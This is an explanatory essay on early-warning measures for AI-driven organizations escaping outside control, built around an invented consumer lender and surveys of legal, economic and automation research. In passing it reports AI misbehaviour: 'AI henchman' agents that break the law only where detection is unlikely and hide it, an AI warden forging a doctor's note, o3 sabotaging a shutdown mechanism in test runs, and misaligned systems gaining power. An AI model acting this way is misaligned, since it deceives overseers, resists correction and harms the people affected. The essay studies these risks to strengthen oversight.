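# Leading indicators that AI-driven organizations are weakening outside control

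## How do outsiders control an organization, and how could AI agents weaken that control?

Outside control is the ability of people outside an organization to see what it does, stop it, or impose consequences on it. Regulators, courts, auditors, creditors and shareholders all have some of this control. Employees do too, even though they work inside the organization, because they can refuse its orders and tell outsiders what they know. Most of these controls developed when organizations could act only through people. Companies have now begun to give work to AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. In an AI-driven organization, AI agents do a large share of the work or make a large share of the decisions. Finding leading indicators, which are measurements that change early enough for people to act before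 outsiders lose control, first requires knowing what that control depends on.

Such an organization can be very small. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder hires nobody. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for product ideas, a third forecasts revenue for investors, and no person oversees them. If the forecasts amount to fraud, the agent cannot be held liable because it has no legal personality, and Kolt expects a court to have trouble holding the founder liable for what an autonomous system did.

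A more ordinary firm better illustrates the channels of control. Suppose a consumer lender has forty loan officers, a compliance manager, a small finance team and a chief executive. The officers read applications, call applicants' employers, set interest rates within a permitted band and decide who gets a loan. The lender then replaces all forty officers with AI agents and keeps the chief executive and a few others.

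### The channels and the people in them

The law controls a company largely through the people who act for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the United States. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and is personally liable for carrying one out. Directors who intentionally make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith, and they must also watch for violations by others. Certain offences disqualify a person from serving as a company officer. So if the chief executive tells a loan officer to charge one ethnic group more, the officer has personal reasons to refuse, since obeying could mean losing a career, savings and perhaps liberty. An AI agent has none of these to lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that the analogy between AI agents and human agents fails here because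 nobody can punish an AI system the way they can punish a person.

The lender's agents might break the law selectively rather than at random. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to whoever it works for and obeys the law only where breaking it might get that person into trouble. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. Such an agent complies wherever detection is likely, which makes detection much more important.

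Regulators and their inspectors are responsible for detecting wrongdoing. An examiner at the lender reads files, but she also asks an officer why he turned an applicant down, then asks his colleague about the same decision. This depends on people who remember the decision, can be questioned separately, and face a penalty for lying. Once agents make the decisions, she has logs and whatever explanation the system generates on request, which may not describe how it made the decision. Complete logs could be more useful to her than the memories of forty officers. But the lender decides which records to keep unless someone compels it to keep them all, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent's memory may be erasable.

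Courts need witnesses and people to carry out their orders. A prosecutor investigating the old lender could offer a junior officer leniency in return for testimony against the chief executive. O'Keefe and colleagues expect this to work badly on AI henchmen, which have no interests of their own to bargain over. A judge can still forbid the lender to use a particular pricing rule, and the order still binds the company. Human staff mostly stop when they receive such an order, but according to O'Keefe and colleagues, an agent not designed to respect injunctions would keep looking for ways to benefit its principal without risking contempt.

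The lender's auditor relies on duties being split between people. Firms commonly ensure that the person who approves a loan cannot also pay it out and book it, so fraud takes at least two people, either of whom may reveal it. If copies of one model do all these jobs, the duties are still split on paper, but the copies share the same faults and may follow the same instruction. This is an inference from how audits work, not an observed failure, and a lender could reduce the risk by using systems from different suppliers or keeping a person at one of the steps.

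Creditors and shareholders depend least on an organization's human staff for their control. The bank that funds the lender can call in its credit line whether people or AI agents assess the loans, and shareholders can still vote out the board. But both need accurate information and managers who fear losing their jobs. Automation affects the information, since agents may now write the reports that creditors read. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI henchmen could use complicated financial arrangements to keep a principal's assets away from creditors. Another problem is who answers for money that an agent itself holds or pays. A lender with no payroll may also need less outside cash, which would give it less reason to keep its bank satisfied.

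Outsiders seem to lose the most control when AI agents replace employees. Suppose the chief executive wants to inflate the incomes on loan applications so that more of them pass. At the new lender, she only has to change an instruction to the AI agents. At the old lender, she would need many of the forty employees to go along, and any of them could refuse, resign or call the regulator. Outsiders could also notice a run of resignations.

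Whether the agents then comply depends on how their developer built them, and some developers try to make them refuse. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long statement of intended values and behaviour, published as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A passage from it, quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require agents to refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings such as government.

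So AI agents that replace staff could in principle still refuse orders, though perhaps not reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, objects that nobody can reduce the behaviour of a system trained by deep learning to fixed rules, so developers cannot simply install lawfulness as a component. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, worry that Anthropic's constitutional language obscures who actually has the power to shape the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Copies of one model are also much more alike than human officers are. One officer in forty may refuse an order that the other thirty-nine accept, whereas wording that gets past one copy of a model will probably get past the rest. And an agent's refusal stays inside the firm unless someone has given the agent a way to report it.

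### The argument from participation

Employees also matter to a larger argument about why institutions serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims that people keep economies and states tolerably responsive in two ways. They exert explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, which the paper suggests may matter more, because institutions need human work and thought to function and so cannot stray too far from what people will tolerate. People rarely notice this implicit influence because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

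The economic argument is that people have money to spend mainly because they do useful work, and firms make what people want because people have the money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI systems do the work, households lose their wages, and demand gradually shifts away from what households want. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with people who might refuse an order. This dependence can shrink without any AI system plotting to reduce it, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, so each has a reason to drop it. Institutions cannot be counted on to correct one another either, since an automated industry can spend its profits on lobbying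 the state that was supposed to restrain it.

The nearest thing to evidence is the experience of rentier states, which rely more on oil or similar income than on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that such governments can become more independent of their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, repeat the comparison and name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. They also claim that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, an overstatement that is hard to reconcile with conditions in Saudi Arabia. The comparison is better evidence about whether a government has to respond to its citizens than about how well they live, and it is still only an analogy for AI-driven organizations.

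The argument is also about whole societies, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to one firm. If our lender alone automates, its borrowers still earn wages elsewhere and still vote. But the lender no longer has to offer working conditions, or pursue business, that forty people will accept. That need restrained the lender even though no statute imposed it. The wage and tax parts of the argument apply only when a great many firms automate, and even then the usual statistics might not show people losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which output grows and people stay fairly rich through ownership or redistribution, but their influence still declines. They therefore want new measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount those systems spend without supervision.

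### Control lost to leaders and control lost to systems

None of this requires anybody to want power, but a separate argument concerns leaders who do, and how many people they need. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an elected head of state who hopes to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, so a diverse, imperfectly loyal workforce is a safeguard. Replacing that workforce with loyal henchmen weakens the safeguard. The same holds for our earlier example of the chief executive and the inflated incomes. The law copes with sole traders, who have no colleagues to object, partly because one person can do only so much in a week. With agents, one person could run a lender that used to need forty officers, and perhaps a much bigger one.

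In that case outsiders lose control and the chief executive keeps it or gains more. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often concentrates on power gathering in a small group of people, and they ask readers to also consider power passing to the AI systems at the expense of people generally. At the lender, for example, the chief executive might tell the agents to reduce defaults, and they might begin turning away applicants by some pattern she did not ask for and cannot see in the reports. She could not easily reverse it, because she has let go everyone who knew how to assess a loan by hand.

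The remedy depends on whether the chief executive commands the agents. If she does, outsiders can still influence her through fines, prosecution or dismissal, but if she doesn't, punishing her may change very little about what the agents do next. The two cases also need different measurements, because proof that management can switch the agents off within a minute is evidence that management controls the agents, but almost no evidence that outsiders control management.

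One can lead to the other, though. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, one commenter argued that a person attempting this would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use other people to keep them in check. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from those of the people it serves, to gain power itself. For example, if a chief executive dismisses everyone who might refuse her orders, she also loses the people who might notice the agents going wrong.

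### The objection from legal duty

A lawyer could argue that existing law already addresses much of this. The lender owes borrowers the same duties whether people or agents assess the loans. A regulator can still withdraw its licence, and a court can seize its bank account and loan book, or dissolve it if it repeatedly breaks the law. Legal scholars have also proposed making those who deploy an agent liable for its wrongs, much as employers are liable for wrongs by their staff.

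Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers had tried this defence before the rule took effect on January 1, 2026. The rule adds to an older general duty of care, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, so an injured borrower would have had a starting point for a claim even without it. On paper, then, the law still applies in full if AI replaces the forty officers.

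This seems right, and it means that an AI-driven firm is still subject to the law. But to enforce a legal duty, someone has to prove the breach and find a person who can be held responsible for it, and do both in time.

A borrower who sues must first prove that the agent's decision caused her loss, because the Californian section still lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability. The lender may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The lender holds the records that would settle the matter. If they are complete, she may be better off than when only a loan officer knew why a loan was refused. But she has neither records nor an officer to call as a witness if the agents' memory is gone.

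Outside control also depends on having a person to hold responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison run by an "AI warden". A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop it. If a human warden had done this, the prisoner could sue that warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. But the blinded prisoner can sue no one, because the AI warden is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state itself is immune from suit. This result depends heavily on state immunity, which a private lender does not have, so its borrowers can always sue the company. Still, both cases lack an individual to hold responsible. Shareholders ultimately bear a fine on the company, while penalties on individuals require someone who gave the order or knew of it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest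 that agents might hide their lawbreaking even from the person they serve, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

Time may be the hardest of these to supply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for conduct that is harmless at human speed and scale but harmful when it is faster or more widespread. To spread an unlawful pricing rule through the old lender, managers had to brief forty officers, some of whom would have asked questions, and the rule would have taken weeks to reach borrowers. Agents can start applying it to every application the same afternoon. If the examiner comes once a year, the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, can stay open for most of that year. A judgment at the end of the year does little for borrowers if the lender has run out of money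 by then.

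## What makes a measurement an early warning?

A lagging indicator changes only after outsiders have lost some control or somebody has been harmed. A judgment that reaches the lender after a year is one example. A leading indicator changes earlier, while outsiders can still act. One candidate at the lender is the share of loan decisions that an examiner can reconstruct from the records. If that share falls, an unlawful pricing rule becomes easier to hide, and the drop may be visible before anyone has written such a rule.

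Whether a measurement is early enough depends partly on how often someone takes it. If the lender's records start to deteriorate three months before its agents begin to overcharge borrowers, the regulator would notice in time by sampling the records monthly, but probably not by visiting once a year.

A measurement can also lag one event and lead another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics of how far AI companies have automated their own research and how this affects oversight. The paper acknowledges that many of these are lagging indicators, because they register automation that has already happened, and that there may be much less time to intervene once a worrying trend appears. But an organization has to adopt AI agents before it can use them to escape outside control, so a metric that lags automation can still give early warning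 of lost control. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, change earlier still, but nobody can use them to predict precisely what a workplace will automate.

### Exposure measures and control measures

Some candidate indicators are exposure measures, which record how much an organization relies on AI agents. For a lender, these include the share of loans that agents decide and the amount of money they may pay out without asking. Others are control measures, which record how well people can still see, stop or sanction what the agents do. An examiner could time how long the lender's agents take to stop after a court order, or plant errors in loan files and count how many the reviewers notice.

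Rising exposure is not a warning sign by itself. The lender's agents might go from deciding a tenth of applications to deciding nearly all of them. But if every decision leaves a complete record, staff can halt the agents within a minute, and a named manager answers for the results, outsiders might control the lender better than they did when it had forty officers. An alarm based on exposure alone would also go off at every firm that adopted agents successfully, so regulators would soon ignore it.

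Falling control is alarming at a firm where exposure is also rising, because more depends on the agents just as people become less able to correct them. At a firm that barely uses agents, falling control is still worth fixing, but the agents can do little damage. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI systems at AI companies take a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in their output increase. They recommend reading metrics in combination, since none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

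A control measure that stays level is easy to misread. Suppose the lender makes 500 decisions a day and its compliance staff review 50 of them, or one in ten. If agents raise the total to 5,000 and the staff still review 50, they see only one in a hundred, but a report of hours spent on review would show no change.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues' framework explains why the level reading misleads. They define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what people actually do with that capacity, and the oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved. Capacity is not part of the subtraction because an organization can have capacity without using it, whether to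 save money or through negligence.

Suppose that 500 of the lender's 5,000 daily decisions need a human check because the loans are large or unusual. The staff have time to check 300 but check only 50. The gap is the 450 decisions that needed a check and did not get one. Hiring more reviewers would not necessarily reduce it, since the lender does not use most of the reviewing time it already has.

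Chan and colleagues developed the framework for AI research, but most of the ways they expect automation to narrow the gap would also apply at a lender. Agents can take over routine work, which frees people to check results, and they leave extensive logs. An employer can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept, and can have other AI systems do some of the monitoring. The demand for oversight may also fall if agents make fewer mistakes than people.

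Automation can widen the gap in the same ways. An employer may lay off the people whom automation frees up, or have them produce more. Those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that came from doing the work, so they notice fewer errors. Some of the agents' work may also be too difficult for them to follow. Agents may make more mistakes than people, and they work faster, so more output needs review every hour.

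Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between observers. Detailed logs may improve the chief executive's oversight of the agents without helping a regulator that cannot read them, so anyone reporting a measurement has to specify whose oversight it describes.

The gap is also hard to quantify. Any real lender and its regulator would argue over my figure of 500 decisions that need checking, because checks cost money and the two would weigh that cost differently. Chan and colleagues avoid this argument by considering only changes in demand. That is reasonable, but their metrics can therefore show a gap widening without showing whether it was large to begin with.

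The gap also doesn't have to widen smoothly. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate nearly all of its research and still depend on people for one step, such as choosing the overall direction. Automating that step might speed up research dramatically but barely change the metrics. Similarly, replacing the lender's last employee who can refuse to release a payment would change the headcount by only one, even though no employee could then block a payment.

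### Indications and warning

Intelligence analysts have long had to warn of events that are rare and that somebody may be hiding. Their method, called indications and warning, took shape in the United States during the Cold War as a way to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply it to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

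The method distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a development that analysts decide in advance to look for, such as troops moving towards a border. An indication is evidence that the development is happening. With a list of indicators, analysts know what evidence to collect, and officials can prepare a response before they need one.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators, all of them behaviours of AI models:

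- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the operator's
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but causes harm in new situations
- drift, in which a model's good behaviour gradually degrades

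One indication comes from Palisade Research, which tested whether models would let their computing environment shut down mid-task. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

A scale of warning levels then summarizes the evidence. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the seven behaviours, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour. At level 3, the incidents form consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. Level 4 is therefore partly a lagging indicator, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may already be widely used by then. They add that AI systems may act too fast for people to respond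 and that control may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. They do not say which level applies now.

This scale could miss the lender entirely. If the lender's agents carry out every unlawful instruction from the chief executive, they need not scheme, drift or resist shutdown, so the lender would stay at level 0 while the regulator lost track of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, but none of their seven indicators measures what people do. The method would still work with a different list of indicators. For example, a regulator could decide in advance to record every firm it finds that cannot name a person responsible for a decision.

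The scale does not assign probabilities to its levels. Nobody knows how many situations at level 3 would reach level 5, so an official cannot tell from the scale how often its warnings are false alarms.

### Signals of currency crises

Economists have tried to count false alarms in predicting currency crises, in which a country's currency loses much of its value or its central bank uses up foreign reserves defending it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, monitor several economic indicators and treat each as signalling a crisis within the next 24 months whenever it passes a threshold. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, reproduced the method at the International Monetary Fund and tested it on later crises.

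The method sets each threshold relative to a country's own history. Growth in domestic credit might count as a signal when it is in the highest fifth of that country's past readings, for example. The same approach would suit organizations, since a normal level of automation at a software company could be extraordinary at a hospital. Every month of past data then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
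|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals wrongly with how often it signals rightly:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The ratio divides the share of calm months with a false signal by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. An indicator that signalled at random would have a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio is better. The economists choose the threshold that minimizes the ratio.

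Using data up to April 1995, Berg and Pattillo found the lowest ratio, 0.25, for the real exchange rate (the value of a currency adjusted for prices), measured against its trend. Export growth had a ratio of 0.60. Kaminsky and colleagues had also named output and equity prices among their best indicators, but in Berg and Pattillo's sample, which covered different countries and dates, their ratios were 1.14 and 1.59, which made them useless as warnings.

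Berg and Pattillo then asked how well the method would have warned of the Asian crises of 1997. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and counted an alarm whenever it exceeded 25%. Of 460 monthly readings, 83 were alarms, and 52 of those were false. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the other readings, so the alarms were somewhat informative. But they came in only a quarter of the months that preceded a crisis. With the cutoff at 50%, five of the six alarms were right, but the method missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

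Overall accuracy would have concealed this failure. The stricter cutoff classified 74% of the readings correctly, but never predicting a crisis would have scored 73%. The rarer an outcome is, the higher the accuracy of an indicator that never predicts it.

Later work was slightly more favorable to the method. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that an extended version anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well. According to a later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, her results support using the signals to find vulnerable countries, but the signals gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

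### How many alarms would be right?

Even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms when few organizations are escaping outside control. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 organizations are escaping. An examiner tries to reconstruct a sample of decisions from each organization's logs and flags the organizations where she fails. This test catches 80% of the escaping organizations, which is 16 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Only 16 of her 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

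The log test has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125, half that of the best currency indicator. Six in seven of its alarms are false because organizations under control outnumber those escaping it 49 to 1. The test is still useful because an alarm raises the estimated chance that an organization is escaping control from 2% to 14%. That could justify an inspection but hardly the loss of a licence.

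Suppose the examiner adds a test based on complaints that customers send directly to a public ombudsman, with the same error rates. If the tests are independent, an organization under control that fails the log test is no more likely to fail the complaint test than other organizations under control. If she raises an alarm only when an organization fails both tests, she gets about 13 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 57% are right. But she misses about seven of the 20 organizations instead of four. If she raises an alarm when an organization fails either test, she catches about 19 of the 20 but gets 186 false alarms.

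| Rule for raising an alarm | Escaping organizations flagged | Others flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log test alone | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both tests, independent | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Both tests, half of the log test's false alarms repeated | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| Either test, independent | 19 | 186 | 9% |

The 57% depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent. Suppose the examiner replaces the complaints with the organization's own report of who approved each decision. A recent change of software supplier may leave innocent gaps in both a lender's logs and its approval report. If half of the organizations that the log test wrongly flags also fail the new test, 49 false alarms remain and only 21% of alarms are right. If the two tests always agreed, the second would add nothing and the figure would return to 14%.

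Both tests can also miss the same organizations if their errors are correlated. A firm that falsifies its logs will probably falsify its approval report too. This is a serious problem for many of Chan and colleagues' metrics, because AI companies would collect most of them internally and outsiders would struggle to verify them. A measurement from outside the firm, such as from its customers or bank, may be more useful than an otherwise better one from the firm itself.

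The examiner can also use exposure measures to decide where to apply the log test. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 organizations rely heavily on agents, and all 20 that are escaping are among them. If she tests only those 200, she still catches 16 but wrongly flags only 18 others, so 47% of her alarms are correct. A failed control measure therefore deserves more attention at a highly exposed firm, although high exposure alone does not show that anything is wrong there.

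### Testing a warning without known cases

These figures assume that we know how many organizations are escaping and how often the test catches them. If 2 in 1,000 were escaping, fewer than 2% of the log test's alarms would be right, and if 200 were, about two-thirds would be. Nobody can tell which number is closer to the truth today, because there are few or no known cases of an AI-driven organization escaping outside control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described a similar lack of evidence for AI systems themselves, writing in February 2026 that hard evidence of their potential for loss of control "does not yet exist".

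The economists had far more data. Berg and Pattillo could use data on as many as 70 crises, and Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries. They also had a definition of a crisis that anyone could apply to the data, based on unusually large falls in the exchange rate and reserves. No comparable definition exists for an organization that is escaping control, so people could argue indefinitely about which cell of the table a firm belongs in.

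Having only a few cases could be nearly as bad as having none. Berg and Pattillo warn that researchers who search many variables to explain a few crises can easily find a meaningless pattern. Suppose five organizations have escaped control and researchers try 50 worthless signals that each go off at random half the time. The chance that any one signal flags all five is 1 in 32, so one or two of the 50 will probably have a perfect record. *Predicting Financial Crises* reports that the currency method long lacked a way to tell such luck from real predictive power. It proposes a statistical test based on resampling the data, which requires data on past crises.

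Even a sound pattern may not last. Berg and Pattillo note that models built on countries that restrict capital flows may fail once capital can move freely. Kaminsky is more optimistic and argues that the Asian crises were not a new kind because, like earlier crises, they struck economies already in distress. The equivalent question here is whether an AI-driven firm would escape control in the way that badly governed firms always have. If it would, old corporate failures are useful test cases. But if agents change how firms escape control, for instance by removing the employees who used to resign or talk, those failures could lead examiners to look for the wrong things.

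If a regulator acts on a successful warning and the organization comes back under control, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. Firms may also learn to stay just under a published threshold.

An examiner can still partly check how well a test works. She can estimate the false-alarm half of its noise-to-signal ratio by applying it to organizations that recently passed a thorough inspection. She could estimate the other half, how often the test detects failures, by staging them. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. A regulator could similarly have the lender run an unlawful pricing rule on fictitious applicants and see whether the log test detects it. Staged failures may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because an AI system told to misbehave may act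 differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

Regulators can also test signals against lesser failures that happen more often, such as a firm carrying out a court order late. They can set their thresholds now, before they know the outcomes, and inspect a random sample of both the organizations that trigger an alarm and those that don't. In the invented example, 886 organizations pass the log test and four of them are escaping, so inspectors should expect to visit about 220 to find one. Finding a lesser failure would take far fewer visits.

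## How much of the work and how many of the decisions have passed to AI agents?

To inspect the most exposed firms first, an examiner has to find out how much each firm relies on AI agents. Companies publish figures on this, but the figures measure different things and are easy to confuse. Some give the share of output, such as lines of code, that AI produces, and others give the share of tasks in which AI does most of the work. Figures for the share of consequential decisions that AI makes are harder to find, although they matter most to a court or regulator trying to establish who is responsible for a firm's actions.

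The share of work done by AI can differ widely from the share of decisions it makes, even within a single firm. Suppose the lender keeps its forty officers, but agents write every file note, credit summary and letter. AI produces nearly all the output, but an officer still decides every loan. If the officers instead write up the files and an agent returns only "approve" or "refuse", AI produces perhaps one word in a thousand but makes all the decisions.

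Output is easier to count than decisions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not show who decided what the code should do. The amount of code is also a poor measure of its importance, since a model may take 500 lines to do what an engineer would do in 50. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people still constrained the work.

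### Epoch AI's automation scale

Measuring the share of tasks that AI agents do requires a list of tasks. Economists often use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States, but its entries are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, published a finer list of over sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It sorted the tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Epoch AI split a task if two parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

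It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. The table paraphrases them and adds an invented example from the lender.

| Level | What AI does | A loan application at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An officer reads the file and decides |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The officer has AI polish a letter |
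| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarizes bank statements and the officer checks the summary |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | AI verifies income and drafts an assessment, and the officer decides |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The officer asks an agent to process the application, then approves the result |
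| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent decides and pays out the loan |

At AL4, a person still has to approve the output, although the word "leads" suggests that AI is in charge. At AL5, there may be nobody left to refuse an order or answer a regulator's questions. The step from AL4 to AL5 therefore matters more for outside control than any earlier step, provided that the approval at AL4 is genuine. The scale does not measure whether it is.

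Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble human work, so a list based on human tasks could miss them. Its example is a memo summarizing the main results, which AI systems might not need if they can share information in other ways. If they stopped writing such memos, an examiner would also lose a record she could have read.

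### How Anthropic built its index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July, including Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted these into 542 groups at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

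Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. By subtraction, at least 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because it counts only work that has reached AL4. Suppose 100 tasks were all at AL3 in February and 26 of them had moved to AL4 by August. The share that AI leads would rise from zero to 26%, but the average level would rise only from 3 to 3.26. The move to AL4 still matters, because the researcher goes from making the decisions to approving them. But the full distribution gives an earlier warning than the AL4 share, because it shows how much work is at AL3 and could move up quickly after one good model release.

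The 26% also depends on how the task categories are weighted. If all 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and choosing which model to train next might count no more than labelling charts. Weighting the categories by hours of human work, or by the harm a mistake could do, would give different percentages.

Work records may introduce another bias by understating what people do, particularly the decisions they make. Agents leave detailed logs, whereas two researchers may settle the direction of a project over lunch and write nothing down.

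Some outside evidence supports the broad picture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's research and development and reported in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's finding that human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. This fits an index with most work at AL3 and none at AL5, but the review is only partly independent because METR also relied on Anthropic's data and staff.

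### What OpenAI's agent-workdays measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agents running. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below total human working time.

Running time does not measure work done, so the fact that 3.1 is 76% of 4.1 does not show that AI now does three-quarters of OpenAI's research. An agent that spends ten minutes writing a program that would take a person all day adds one forty-eighth of an agent-workday. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours without finding a problem adds a full agent-workday. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same problem and discards three of the results, the running time of all four still counts.

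For the human side of the ratio, OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most, but not all, agent use.

The ratio is more useful as a measure of how much there is to supervise. At 3.1 to 1, a person working eight hours has about 25 hours of agent activity to supervise. If the agents are reliable, she may need to look at very little of it, but she could not watch it all.

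OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had intervened at least once. An intervention might be a short hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much help the agents needed.

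These results exclude tasks whose outcomes the classifier could not determine. Open-ended research is probably overrepresented among the excluded tasks because it often has no agreed test of success, and it may also be the work in which people steer agents most. A later fall in interventions could mean either that the agents need less help or that the researchers have stopped watching.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models write), into Epoch AI's categories. Coding was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of runs have also increased notably, but high-level planning has remained a very small share of the output. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

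That may well be true, but counting tokens cannot show it, because important decisions can be very short. If an agent writes 10,000 lines of code and then one sentence choosing the next experiment, almost none of its output counts as planning.

Some of OpenAI's evidence does not depend on ratings. Researchers have been posting fewer requests for help in one of its main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams saw attendance at their office hours decline, and one stopped holding them. This shows a change in how people work, although better software could also have reduced the need for help. The change could also weaken outside control, because colleagues who no longer ask each other for help know less about each other's work, so fewer of them could later tell an investigator what happened.

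### Counting decisions

Even with a complete list of decisions, the share made by AI depends on how they are weighted. Suppose the lender makes 100 loans in a week, 90 of $1,000 each and ten of $1 million each, for a total of $10,090,000. Agents decide 80 of the small loans, and people decide the other ten small ones and all ten large ones. AI then makes 80% of the decisions by count, but 0.8% by value ($80,000).

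| Loans that AI decides | Share by count | Share by value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 small | 80% | 0.8% |
| 90 small | 90% | 0.9% |
| 80 small and 1 large | 81% | 10.7% |
| 80 small and 10 large | 90% | 99.9% |

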